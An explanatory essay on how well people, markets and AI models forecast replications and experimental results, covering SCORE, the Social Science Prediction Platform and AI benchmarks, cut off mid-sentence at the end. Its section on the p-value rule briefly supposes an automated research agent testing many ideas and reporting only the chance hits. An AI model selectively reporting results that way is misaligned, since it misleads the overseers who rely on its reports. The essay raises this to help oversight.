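The largest effort of this kind is SCORE, which the American defence research agency DARPA started in 2019 in the hope of rating how credible published claims are. Its 865 researchers drew claims from 3,900 social science papers, collected human and machine forecasts of whether they would replicate, and tried to replicate a sample.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports the replications. Of 274 claims from 164 papers, 55% replicated, or 49% if each paper counts once. The typical effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

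These rates depend on what counts as success. Across 13 measures proposed by other researchers, such as whether the original effect falls within the replication's margin of error, the rate ranged from 29% to 75%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated studies like those in SCORE and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm verdict. This limits how high any accuracy figure in this field can be. If a tenth of the verdicts are wrong, even someone who knew which effects were real would score only 90%.

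*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) evaluates human forecasts collected by two teams. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets, and repliCATS used discussions. Both had a median AUC of 0.76, meaning that people rated a claim that replicated above one that failed about three times in four. The forecasts covered 3,000 papers, but the researchers could check them against only 37 replications.

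Mody and colleagues report that forecasts were on the right side of 50% for a median of 73% of claims in Replication Markets (range 68% to 76%) and 68% in repliCATS (range 59% to 78%). The Center for Open Science's press release for the programme, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), gives the top of each range, 76% and 78%, which it calls the "best performing metric". It also seems to have swapped the two methods. Jones (2026), who covered the results for *Nature*, likewise wrote that people scored 76–78% "at their best".

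The medians are the better guide, because forecasters can't know in advance which variant will do best. But with only 37 claims, even the medians are imprecise. The margin of error around 73% is about 14 points either way, and the five-point gap between the two methods is a difference of two claims.

### A rule that needs no market

Replication Index also raised the more practical objection that one could simply check the original p-value, and expect a replication only if it was below 0.005, instead of gathering dozens of traders for two weeks. This works because journals favour significant results. A real effect in a large enough sample usually gives a p-value far below 0.05, while a result just below 0.05 is more likely to be partly due to luck or a convenient choice of analysis.

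On the 41 psychology studies, the rule was right 63% of the time, against 71% for the markets. In the larger set of 103 findings, Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of those with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Those rates imply that the rule would have classified about 73% of the findings correctly, the same share as the markets.

However, counting right and wrong answers hides an advantage of the markets, because a price can distinguish a finding with a 55% chance of replicating from one with a 90% chance, while the rule has only two grades. Prices correlated with outcomes at 0.58 and the two p-value grades at 0.46. If each forecast is rescaled to fit the results as closely as possible, its Brier score is the variance of the outcomes times (1 − r²), where r is the correlation. The scores are then 0.165 for the markets and 0.198 for the rule. Both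 benefit from hindsight because the rescaling uses the known results, but they suggest that traders had information that the p-value did not contain.

It is less clear whether they still do when the market's opening prices are based on p-values, as in Replication Markets. A commenter on the Replication Index post, writing as a member of the team, said markets had real signal but reported that the opening prices were doing at least as well as the traders in the interim results. The commenter added that crowds, p-values and crude word-counting programs all reached about 70%, apparently from different clues, but that no combination had done better. Twardy (2021), who led Replication Markets, thought in *Predicting replicability* that 80–90% should be possible, partly because traders in these one-off markets never got feedback to learn from. That may be right, but no market has shown it yet.

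The rule is a sensible default for deciding which results to recheck today. Chandrashekar and colleagues also consider it more practical than a market, though somewhat less accurate, because it requires no new data. But it would be easy to defeat in automated research. If an agent tests a thousand useless ideas, about five should produce p-values below 0.005 by chance, and if it reports only those five, its results will look strong.

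### Automated forecasters

If crude statistics do this well, a program that reads the whole paper might do better, and it could cover millions of papers. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd et al., 2019) presented an early tool for rating laboratory experiments automatically. The original p-value was one of its useful predictors, so the tool partly overlaps with the rule.

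Other programs predict replication from a paper's wording. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, found across 299 replications that a paper's language helped to predict the outcome even after they accounted for the study's design, results and authors. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* re-examined a model that had scored a large part of the psychology literature from its text, and found duplicate papers in the training data and predictions that followed language style. Style can be a useful predictor without affecting whether a finding replicates, but only while authors keep writing the same way. It would probably be of little use for judging thousands of reports written by a single language model.

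SCORE commissioned three automated systems based on simulated markets, features measured from papers, and maps of papers' arguments. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that all three failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. One likely reason is that the teams had few replication outcomes to train the systems on and designed them to predict expert judgements instead. The systems matched the spread of those judgements moderately well, so they may have learned how confident experts tend to be without learning when experts are right.

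*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes markets in which people trade alongside simulated traders. Each simulated trader represents a past replication and bets on papers that resemble it in 41 features, such as statistics and place of publication. The training set held 402 past outcomes. The human traders had $25 each and could read the full paper. These mixed markets did at least as well as the purely artificial ones, except in marketing and education. But each field had only five test studies, so one surprising replication could reverse a field's result.

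The most open test of automated methods so far is the Center for Open Science contest described earlier. As Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes, teams could use any method, including language models. They received the text of each claim, details of the paper and, where available, the effect size and p-value. This is how the three rounds went:

| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Claims that replicated | Replication rate of top-rated fifth minus bottom-rated fifth |
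|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 52% | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 55% | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 46% | 32 points |

The failure in the first round is odd, because the teams had p-values, which should have helped them distinguish to some degree between claims that would replicate and claims that wouldn't. In the second round, teams could also train on the first round's outcomes, which came from the same programme, and seven of the 15 teams were new. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2*, a preprint on the contest, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. It also reports that the best models did as well as or better than earlier attempts on these claims, depending on the comparison.

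The third round used claims from a different project, on health behaviour. Center for Open Science found that the programs still ranked claims fairly well but had become overconfident, as the claims they rated highest replicated much less often than the ratings implied. It suggests that teams had anchored on the earlier replication rates. Anchoring can explain only a little of the decline in performance, because forecasts that are six to nine percentage points too high on average add less than 0.01 to a Brier score. A more worrying possibility is that the programs had learned what replicable claims look like in one collection and relied on that too heavily in another. With 41 claims, chance could also have contributed.

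These scores somewhat overstate the programs' accuracy, because the published comparisons use each team's best set of forecasts, and teams could enter up to three in the first round. A program that beats 0.25 may also still not beat the p-value rule. The Center for Open Science promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's own systems, but had not published it by early December. Its director, Brian Nosek, told Zimmer (2026) of *The New York Times* in April that AI forecasts had some predictive value but would have to become much more accurate before anyone could use them on their own.

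### The head start from a first result

All of these forecasters, human and automated, were given hypotheses that other people had already thought of, stated precisely and tested, nearly always with a positive result. SCORE, for example, selected only positive results. The forecasters therefore had to judge whether the existing evidence was solid, but did not have to work out from theory what would happen.

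Dreber and colleagues used the market prices and the sizes of the studies to estimate the probability that each hypothesis was true at different stages of testing. The median was 9% before any test, 56% after the original positive result, and 98% after a successful replication. An example shows why the first increase is so large. If 9 in 100 hypotheses are true, and studies give positive results for 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, then about 7.2 true and 4.6 false hypotheses test positive, so 61% of the positive results are correct.

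An overseer of automated research could use forecasts like these to decide which of an agent's reported gains to retest. The agent's result would give forecasters the same head start as a published finding, provided the overseer also knew how many ideas the agent had tried and dropped. Before the agent has run anything, forecasters have no p-value or paper to go on, and most of the hypotheses may be wrong. Forecasters have done worse in that position. Marcoci and colleagues note that when experts predicted the results of 22 tests of established theories in new settings, their surveys and markets were both right half the time.

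## Human forecasts of experiments not yet run

Someone forecasting an experiment that hasn't been run has only a description of the plan and their knowledge of similar cases. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, measured how well people can predict results from that information. Nearly 10,000 online workers spent ten minutes on a tedious task, pressing two keys in turn to score points. Each worker got one of 18 sets of instructions, which differed in about one paragraph. Some offered money for points, while others relied on motives such as comparison with other workers. About 550 workers got each version, so the average scores were precise.

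DellaVigna and Pope told academic experts how workers had scored at three rates of pay, then asked them to predict the average score in each of the other 15 versions of the experiment. Of the 314 academics they contacted, 208 gave a full set of forecasts. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores and missed them by about 5% of the average score, while individual academics missed by about 8%. It was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters.

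In some of the 15 versions, most of the academics came closer than their average forecast did, but hardly any did so in all 15. Knowing three of the scores must also have helped the forecasters, because it gave them a sense of how much pay changes effort in this task.

### Why averages beat individuals

People partly err for private reasons, so one guess is too high and the next too low, and these errors tend to cancel in an average. They also err for shared reasons, such as having read the same misleading paper, and those errors stay. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters correlate at ρ. The error of the average of n forecasts then has the variance

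σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The formula comes from adding the variances and covariances of all the errors. There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and averaging divides their total by n². This table gives the share of one forecaster's error variance that remains after averaging.

| Forecasters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 92% |
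| 10 | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% | 90.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% | 90% |

When the correlation between forecasters' errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces the error variance to 55% of one forecaster's, and averaging more never brings it below 50%. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it falls less, to about 74% of one forecaster's error with ten forecasts and never below about 71%.

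We can roughly estimate ρ from the key-pressing task. Averaging the 208 forecasts cut the error from 8% to 5%, a factor of about 0.63, so the variance fell to about 0.39 of its original value. With that many forecasters, the second term of the formula is close to zero, so ρ must be about 0.39. At that correlation, the average of five academics' forecasts would miss by only about 5.7%. This calculation assumes that absolute errors scale like standard deviations, but its result is consistent with DellaVigna and Pope's finding that averaging just five experts greatly improved accuracy.

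A study of lost wallets shows how badly a crowd can predict results when its members share an error. Researchers handed supposedly lost wallets to strangers around the world, varied the amount of money inside, and recorded how many people returned them. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) compares the results with economists' predictions.

| Money in the wallet | Predicted return rate | Actual return rate |
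|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists expected people to return wallets slightly less often when they held more money, but the return rate rose by 27 percentage points. Asking more economists would probably not have helped, because they too would have reasoned that more money makes keeping the wallet more tempting. The economists forecast the exact return rate for the wallet with the most money, even though the reasoning behind their forecasts was wrong.

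### A hundred projects

Fifteen versions of one task can't show how well people forecast experiments in general. The broadest evidence comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and invite predictions before they release the results. Its 2024 surveys covered topics including cash payments to people in the Chicago area, non-compete clauses in job contracts, and air quality at conferences.

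DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform from 2020 to 2024 in *Forecasting Social Science*. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, from more than 4,700 people by the platform's count. The median completed project had 79 forecasts, according to *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?*, a blog post by Miguel and another of the platform's advisers. DellaVigna and Vivalt had results for 66 of the projects, which account for about 34,000 of the forecasts, according to *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results*, their survey asking people to predict how accurate the forecasters had been.

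The average forecast was "quite predictive" of the actual treatment effect, but forecasters overestimated effects on average. Including the other 34 projects could change the size of this bias, and would increase it if researchers take longer to report disappointing results.

People don't always overestimate effects. Otis, reporting on a forecasting workshop, describes a case in which people in Sierra Leone overestimated the effects of experiments there, while academics from rich countries underestimated them. So a correction for optimism has to be based on how similar forecasters have done on similar questions.

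Researchers who overestimate an effect recruit too few people, because they use the expected effect to choose their sample size. If they expect an effect twice its true size and choose a sample that would detect the expected effect 80% of the time, their study will detect the real effect only about 29% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take four times as many people, because the necessary sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to forecasters with a good record, then using the result to plan the sample.

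### When "no effect" is the better forecast

In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), Dillon Bowen used five studies with 640 behavioural scientists to test whether experts do better than someone who always predicts that an intervention will have no effect. In one study, 237 people each estimated the effects of 14 of 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes, such as a reworded letter, to get more people to do something useful. Across the five studies, the scientists predicted no better than simple rules and models, and often worse.

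This is consistent with the finding that average forecasts are informative. Suppose four text messages raise vaccination by 1, 2, 3 and 4 people per hundred, and a forecaster predicts 3, 6, 9 and 12. The forecasts correlate perfectly with the results, but their average squared error is 30, compared with 7.5 for predicting zero every time. For any positive effect τ, a forecast has a smaller error than a prediction of zero only if it lies between 0 and 2τ. Dividing this forecaster's numbers by three would remove the error, but nobody could know to do that without scoring earlier forecasts.

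Evans and colleagues found signs of the same problem in a collection of 104 papers with more than 3,000 forecast outcomes. The results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than they did from zero.

Published research may be one cause of the optimism. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found that the 126 nudge trials they assembled raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for trials in academic journals. Anyone who relied on the journals would have greatly overestimated the effect of an ordinary trial.

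Contrary evidence may not be enough to correct such expectations. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, Mats Ahrenshop and colleagues asked doctoral students, academics and policy practitioners to forecast a field trial, and told a random subset that a pilot had found no effect. Forecasters were far too optimistic whether or not they knew about the pilot, and those who called themselves experts on the topic were especially unwilling to adjust. The pilot result should have lowered the forecasts at least somewhat, even though pilots are usually small and there are good reasons to discount them.

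Forecasts sometimes fail because the theory behind them is wrong. Social Science Prediction Platform's *Example Research using the SSPP* includes a study of whether parents' investment in a child's skills depends on the government benefits they expect the child to receive as an adult. Experts predicted an effect, but the study did not find one. Experts did better on another question in the same collection, about how often governments adopt the results of their own trials. The answer is mostly a base rate, which people who work with governments may know from experience.

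### Who forecasts best

DellaVigna and Pope tested several kinds of expertise, including academic rank, citations, field, earlier work on the same kind of motivation, and experience with online workers, and found that none made forecasts more accurate. Full professors were, if anything, slightly less accurate than assistant professors, and doctoral students did at least as well as the academics. The academics had expected their most cited colleagues to be the most accurate. These results suggest that a laboratory would gain little by asking the leading specialist instead of a crowd.

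People outside research predicted the scores less accurately, particularly the 762 online workers, but those workers ranked the 15 versions just as well as the academics did. They had misjudged the general level of the scores, which made their forecasts less accurate but didn't affect the order. The typical individual in each group had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the true order, while each group's average forecast reached about 0.8 or higher. If the numbers are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.4 means putting about 64% of pairs in the right order, and 0.8 means about 80%. The online workers' average forecast reached 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the academics, though with only 15 versions to rank, this difference could be luck.

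The larger set of projects gives similar results. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were somewhat more accurate than other people, but that expertise in the study's field made no difference.

The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists, found that expertise helped in two tournaments about social trends. In the first, 86 teams received historical data on measures such as life satisfaction and political polarisation and forecast them month by month for a year. On average, the teams did no better than simple statistical models or a sample of the public. But teams were more accurate if they had research expertise in the topic, or if they used simpler models and relied on past data.

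These tournaments may favour specialists more than forecasting experiments would. Someone who has studied a trend for years may know which past jumps were real and which came from a change in how people measured it, but a new intervention has no history of its own to study. The comparison also can't separate knowledge of the topic from other differences between the teams, such as how much care they took.

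A randomised comparison would help with that last problem. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026) designed one for biomedicine in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*. It tests whether reviewers predict the outcomes of research projects better when they know the exact topic well than when they work in the same field but know the topic less well. Funding agencies usually look for reviewers whose own work is as close as possible to the proposal, but this effort is justified only if closeness improves judgement.

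Confidence is an unreliable guide too. In the key-pressing study, doctoral students, MBA students and online workers who expected more of their forecasts to be close were more accurate, but on the prediction platform, higher confidence went with lower accuracy. Vivalt (2025) tracked forecasters across several of the platform's surveys and traced this to overconfident individuals, so a group that lets its most confident member decide may be relying on one of its worst forecasters.

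Past accuracy is a better guide. DellaVigna and Pope found that non-academics who were 100 points more accurate in predicting the results of one simple pay scheme tended to be about 30 points more accurate on the other questions. Among academics, the difference was only 9 points. Using measures like this, DellaVigna and Pope selected the top fifth of undergraduates and doctoral students, who beat the academics by 15% on forecasts not used to select them. They called these people "superforecasters", a term from earlier research on political forecasting.

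DellaVigna and Vivalt also found superforecasters, since people who did well on one study tended to do well on others. The platform's paid panel was more accurate than other users, but repeat users outside the panel were not, so practice alone doesn't seem to be enough. The panel may do better because of how the platform chose its members, because they are paid, or because they are more motivated.

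### Picking the winner

In 2021, Katherine Milkman and colleagues published a study of 54 four-week programmes, designed by thirty scientists, to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Nearly half of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The best one gave people a small reward for coming back after a missed workout. Outside judges who forecast the results failed to predict which programmes would work best.

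Forecasters have a mixed record of picking the better of two policies. Evans and colleagues took pairs of policies that researchers had tested on the same outcome, and checked how often forecasters had favoured the better one. They tried six ways of combining the forecasts, including the mean, the median, the most optimistic answer and the share of forecasters who preferred each policy. Only some of these methods beat random guessing. They describe forecasting performance as weak to moderate in certain tasks.

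Prediction markets don't solve the problem either. Traders were right only half the time in the markets that Domenico Viganola and colleagues ran on 22 new tests of established theories. With 22 questions, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, so the traders may have had some skill.

People can also predict results less accurately than a model even when the effects are large. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Mohammed Alsobay, David Rand and colleagues ran hundreds of versions of a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot that grows and is then divided equally. Some versions also let players pay to punish one another. Allowing punishment raised the group's earnings by up to 43% under some rules and cut them by up to 44% under others.

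They then asked academics and paid online workers to forecast the results of 20 further versions. Each person saw the rules and how the group had done without punishment, and predicted how it would do with punishment. Statistical models trained on the earlier versions beat both the academics and the workers. Unlike the people, the models had data on the combined effects of many different rules, which are hard to learn from reading a few published experiments, each with its own rules.

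### Why some experiments are easier to forecast

Forecasters can have the same skill in two studies and get very different scores, because the score also depends on how much the true effects vary. Suppose a forecaster's errors and the measurement errors in the results are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the true effects have a standard deviation of T points, the correlation between forecasts and results is

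T² / (T² + 1)

With the forecaster's skill held constant, the correlation is 0.9 if the true effects spread over 3 points, 0.5 if they spread over 1 point, and 0.2 if they spread over half a point.

This partly explains why the academics did well on the key-pressing task and the judges did badly on the gym programmes. Workers' effort varied a lot between versions with good pay and versions with hardly any. The true effects of the gym programmes probably differed less, because all the programmes were serious attempts by specialists to solve the same problem, and few specialists would propose something they expected to fail.

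Noise in the results can also make forecasts look less accurate than they are, as it does for replications. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) measures this for AI forecasts, but the noise would affect human forecasts in the same way. For 538 results with a known margin of error, the best model's average squared error was 0.0236, with effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome. Subtracting the noise in the results reduced it to 0.0145, so about 39% of the apparent error came from the experiments. The gym study divided its members among more than 50 groups, so its ranking of the programmes was probably also noisy, and that noise may account for some of the judges' misses.

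Familiarity is harder to measure than spread or noise. The academics in the key-pressing study knew how workers had scored at three rates of pay, and economists have studied pay for a long time. The forecasters of the punishment games also had a baseline, but little experience of how the rules interact. A situation can also seem familiar when it isn't. Most people have an opinion about what others do with money they find, but the economists who forecast the lost-wallet results got the direction of the effect wrong.

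### How far this applies to research on AI

Some of these lessons follow from arithmetic, so they apply to any subject. A laboratory that asks ten of its researchers to forecast a training run gains less if they all know the same unpublished results and favour the same explanations, because their errors will be highly correlated. Adding one person with different information may then help more than adding ten similar people. "No effect" is also a sensible baseline for most proposed changes to training.

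The findings about expertise may not carry over to AI research. Online workers ranked ways of motivating people about as well as economists did, perhaps because they know from their own lives what makes people try harder. Few people have a similar feel for how a language model responds to a change in its training data. Experience with these models could therefore improve forecasts much more than social scientists' specialist knowledge did, but none of the studies tested this.

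Spread and noise vary within AI research as much as they do in social science. Forecasting which of fifty small changes will most improve an already well-tuned training method is much like forecasting the gym programmes. Forecasting whether a model trained on ten times as much data will have a lower loss is closer to forecasting whether people work harder for more pay. An AI laboratory can reduce the noise by repeating a small run many times with different random starting points, which is far cheaper than recruiting thousands of people again. It may be able to afford only one attempt at its largest runs, which leaves the result uncertain as well as the forecast.

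AI research also gives faster feedback. DellaVigna and Pope suspected that people would forecast better if they made more forecasts and saw how they turned out, but a social scientist may wait months or years for a result. A small training run can finish in hours, so a laboratory could score its forecasters on hundreds of questions and soon find out whom to trust and how much to shrink their estimates. However, AI models keep changing, so a researcher who has learned how one generation behaves may have to learn it again for the next, whereas people probably respond to pay now much as they did in 2016.

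## AI models' forecasts of experiments in other sciences

A language model can forecast hundreds of experiments in the time it takes to recruit one panel of academics, and its training data include far more papers than any academic could read. Models now forecast social science experiments about as well as crowds of experts do, but their scores are much lower in chemistry, biology and physics, partly because researchers have tested them differently in those fields.

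### Asking for the result, or simulating the participants

The simpler method is to describe the planned experiment to a model and ask it to predict the result. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, using one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4 correlated with the actual effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. For GPT-3.5, the previous generation, the correlation was 0.07. A poor score may therefore reflect the age of the model more than the difficulty of the task.

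The other method is to have the model play the participants. Suppose researchers want to know whether a message about local jobs makes people more favourable to a solar farm. They ask the model to rate the farm from 1 to 7 as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio who has just read the message. They repeat this for many other invented people, half of whom haven't read it. If the average rating is 4.6 with the message and 4.2 without it, the forecast effect is 0.4 points. The researchers calculate this themselves, as they would with real participants, instead of asking the model to predict the effect.

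Simulation also gives a forecast for each kind of participant, but it only works when the subject of the experiment can answer questions. Subjects in the natural sciences, such as batteries, can't, so researchers testing models in these fields ask them to predict the result directly.

### Simulated survey experiments

In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which limits selective reporting. The effects implied by GPT-4's simulations correlated strongly with the real ones. In an earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues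 reported a correlation of 0.85 across a slightly different set of 476 effects. The simulations were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts.

The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff. GPT-4 could have learned some of the other results in training, but that can't explain most of its success.

GPT-4 was good at identifying the stronger messages but much less accurate about the sizes of their effects. According to the economist Steve Bickley, who reviewed the study, its estimates were around twice as big as the real results. An estimate twice the real effect is no more accurate than predicting no effect. As with the human forecasts, anyone using GPT-4's estimates to choose a sample size would need to shrink them first.

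Bickley also reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts gave better accuracy than either alone. We would expect this if people and models err partly for different reasons, because averaging reduces only the errors they don't share.

GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the 606 effects in 15 "megastudies", which, like the gym study, test many interventions on the same outcome. The correlations were still comparable to those for experts' pooled forecasts. The true effects may have been too similar to rank easily, as with the gym programmes.

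Simulation also seems to work better for overall effects than for finer detail. *The AI interviewer* cites an attempt to repeat 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. The simulation reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are effects that depend on another factor, as when a message persuades the young but not the old. Bickley notes that GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* study were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants than for others.

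Predicting individuals is harder still. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that "digital twins", models set up to answer as particular real people, don't yet reproduce those people's views. This is consistent with the good results for averages, because a simulation can get the difference between two groups right even if it is wrong about almost everyone in them. More training on human data can help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). In studies the models had never seen, the best model's simulated answers matched the spread of real answers 36% more closely.

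### Direct forecasts of field experiments

In a field experiment, people go about their normal lives and often don't know they are in a study. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a GPT model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 such experiments in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, the model read the experiment's set-up and chose between the real conclusion, its reverse, and a statement that there was no relationship. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

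That baseline is probably too low. Journals prefer positive findings, so someone who always ruled out "no relationship" would usually be guessing between two options. The experiments also date from 2000 to 2024, so the model may have trained on many of the papers. When Chen and colleagues asked each question several times, the model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, and asking again would rarely correct those errors. The failures were more common in experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

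Vivalt set a harder test by asking models to predict the size of each effect. Six models without web access received the registered plans of economics trials and forecast results that first appeared after the models' training cutoffs. The newest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome such as enrolling in a programme, that would be an error of less than three percentage points if half of people enrolled.

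Human experts had found it difficult to beat a baseline of always predicting no effect, but Astra beat it easily. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract the noise in the results, Astra's error was 62% lower than always predicting zero. Astra also exaggerated effects far less than GPT-4 had. A line fitted through its forecasts and the results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean no systematic exaggeration. But nobody collected human forecasts for these trials, so we don't know whether Astra would have beaten a crowd of economists.

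The trials were probably easier to forecast than most. Vivalt favoured detailed plans, and models tended to be more accurate when a plan was longer. Of 14,103 questions drawn from the plans, only 1,459 matched a published result closely enough to use. Leaked results are a smaller concern, because the models still beat the average-effect baseline after Vivalt removed the papers each model had forecast best, up to half of the sample.

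### Choosing the real abstract

The first prominent test outside social science was BrainBench, which Ken Luo and colleagues at University College London published in 2024. They had experts rewrite the results in summaries of real neuroscience papers to be plausible but wrong. People and models then tried to pick the real version from each pair. Fifteen models averaged 81% accuracy and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. Even the neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert in the topic reached 66%.

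The models didn't answer in words. For each version, the researchers computed the perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words or word pieces, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one, given all the text before it. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

This measure can't separate knowledge of neuroscience from familiarity with how scientists write. Suppose the real summary says that activity "increased", which the model gives a 30% chance, and the altered one says "decreased", which it gives a 10% chance. That adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the altered version's total. Suppose the person who altered it also replaced a phrase that had a 10% chance with an awkward one that had a 1% chance. That adds another ln 10, or about 2.3. The awkward phrase counts for about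 twice as much as the result, so the model could pick the right summary even if the chances of "increased" and "decreased" were swapped.

GPT-4, rather than experts, wrote some of the test's altered summaries (100 of 300, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*), and those could have a distinct style. When Luo's team trained a model further on neuroscience papers, its accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, but such training would teach a model both what neuroscientists find and how they phrase it. The models were also right more often when the perplexities of the two versions were further apart, which could reflect familiarity with either the findings or the phrasing. A fairer test would ask the model for the result before showing it any version.

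### Questions from physics, biology and chemistry

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) did that for many of its questions. Specialists wrote the 405 questions from papers that appeared after March 2025, half in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. About 40% were multiple choice. For the rest, the models had to explain what would happen or give a number within a range that the specialists would accept. The models had no web access.

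The 15 models answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. Three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and each answered questions in their own subfield. Neither the models nor the experts did much better than the roughly 10% to 13% that someone would have scored by guessing on the multiple-choice questions and getting everything else wrong. The newest models tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old, and current ones may do better.

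Giving the models background facts that specialists had selected from earlier papers raised their accuracy by about three points, while having the models write out facts themselves usually lowered it. The models often already had the useful knowledge but were bad at picking out which facts mattered for the experiment. A list of facts helped even when it included ones they could state correctly if asked.

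### Ranking laboratory experiments

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) let AI agents look things up and run calculations, as a working scientist can, instead of answering from memory. The agents had up to eight hours per task, a web connection and a graphics processor, and they could install any software. The instructions forbade looking up the original study or results from similar experiments. Each agent had to predict how a set of candidates, such as 13 additives or 271 hydrogels, ranked in a laboratory's measurements. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured rankings.

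These are the results on 100 tasks from published papers, adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Tasks scored | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | 0.478 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 100 | 0.431 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 0.424 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 0.421 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 100 | 0.409 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 0.393 |
| Seven others | 94–100 | 0.227–0.315 |

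The typical run put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. A laboratory that could test only one candidate would have picked the best one 25% to 45% of the time by following an agent's first choice, compared with 16% by choosing at random. This is useful if the experiment is expensive, but the laboratory would still usually miss the best candidate.

Claude Opus 5.5's top score covers fewer than half the tasks because Anthropic's filter for biological risk stopped it on 56 of them. The filter stopped Claude Fable 5.1 on 69. Neither model completed any medicine tasks, and most of the tasks they did complete were in materials science. The other agents didn't score detectably worse on the refused tasks, and Opus 5.5 also came first on the 28 tasks that every agent completed, so its lead may be real. But anyone who needs forecasts across all of these fields would get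 more of them from GPT-6 Astra.

Tu and colleagues also deliberately made the public tasks harder. They left out experiments in which the result simply rises or falls with one setting, and they chose 71 of the 100 tasks partly for difficulty, which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot. This probably lowered the scores, Astra's in particular. Another 16 tasks came from unpublished experiments and were chosen without using model scores. Agents that completed at least nine of those averaged between 0.206 and 0.405, so selection for difficulty can't be the main reason for the low scores. The results of unpublished experiments also can't have leaked, and 12 of the 13 agents still beat random ranking on those tasks.

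### One task in detail

One public task concerns a copper-catalyzed reaction that removes an amine group from a molecule and attaches a carbon ring. A laboratory ran it 13 times with the same starting material, changing only the base, and measured how much product each run gave. The agent has to rank the 13 bases by yield, given the recipe and the structures but no measurements.

GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, worked on this for 6.6 hours, revised its ranking twice and scored 0.75. For n candidates without ties, the score is

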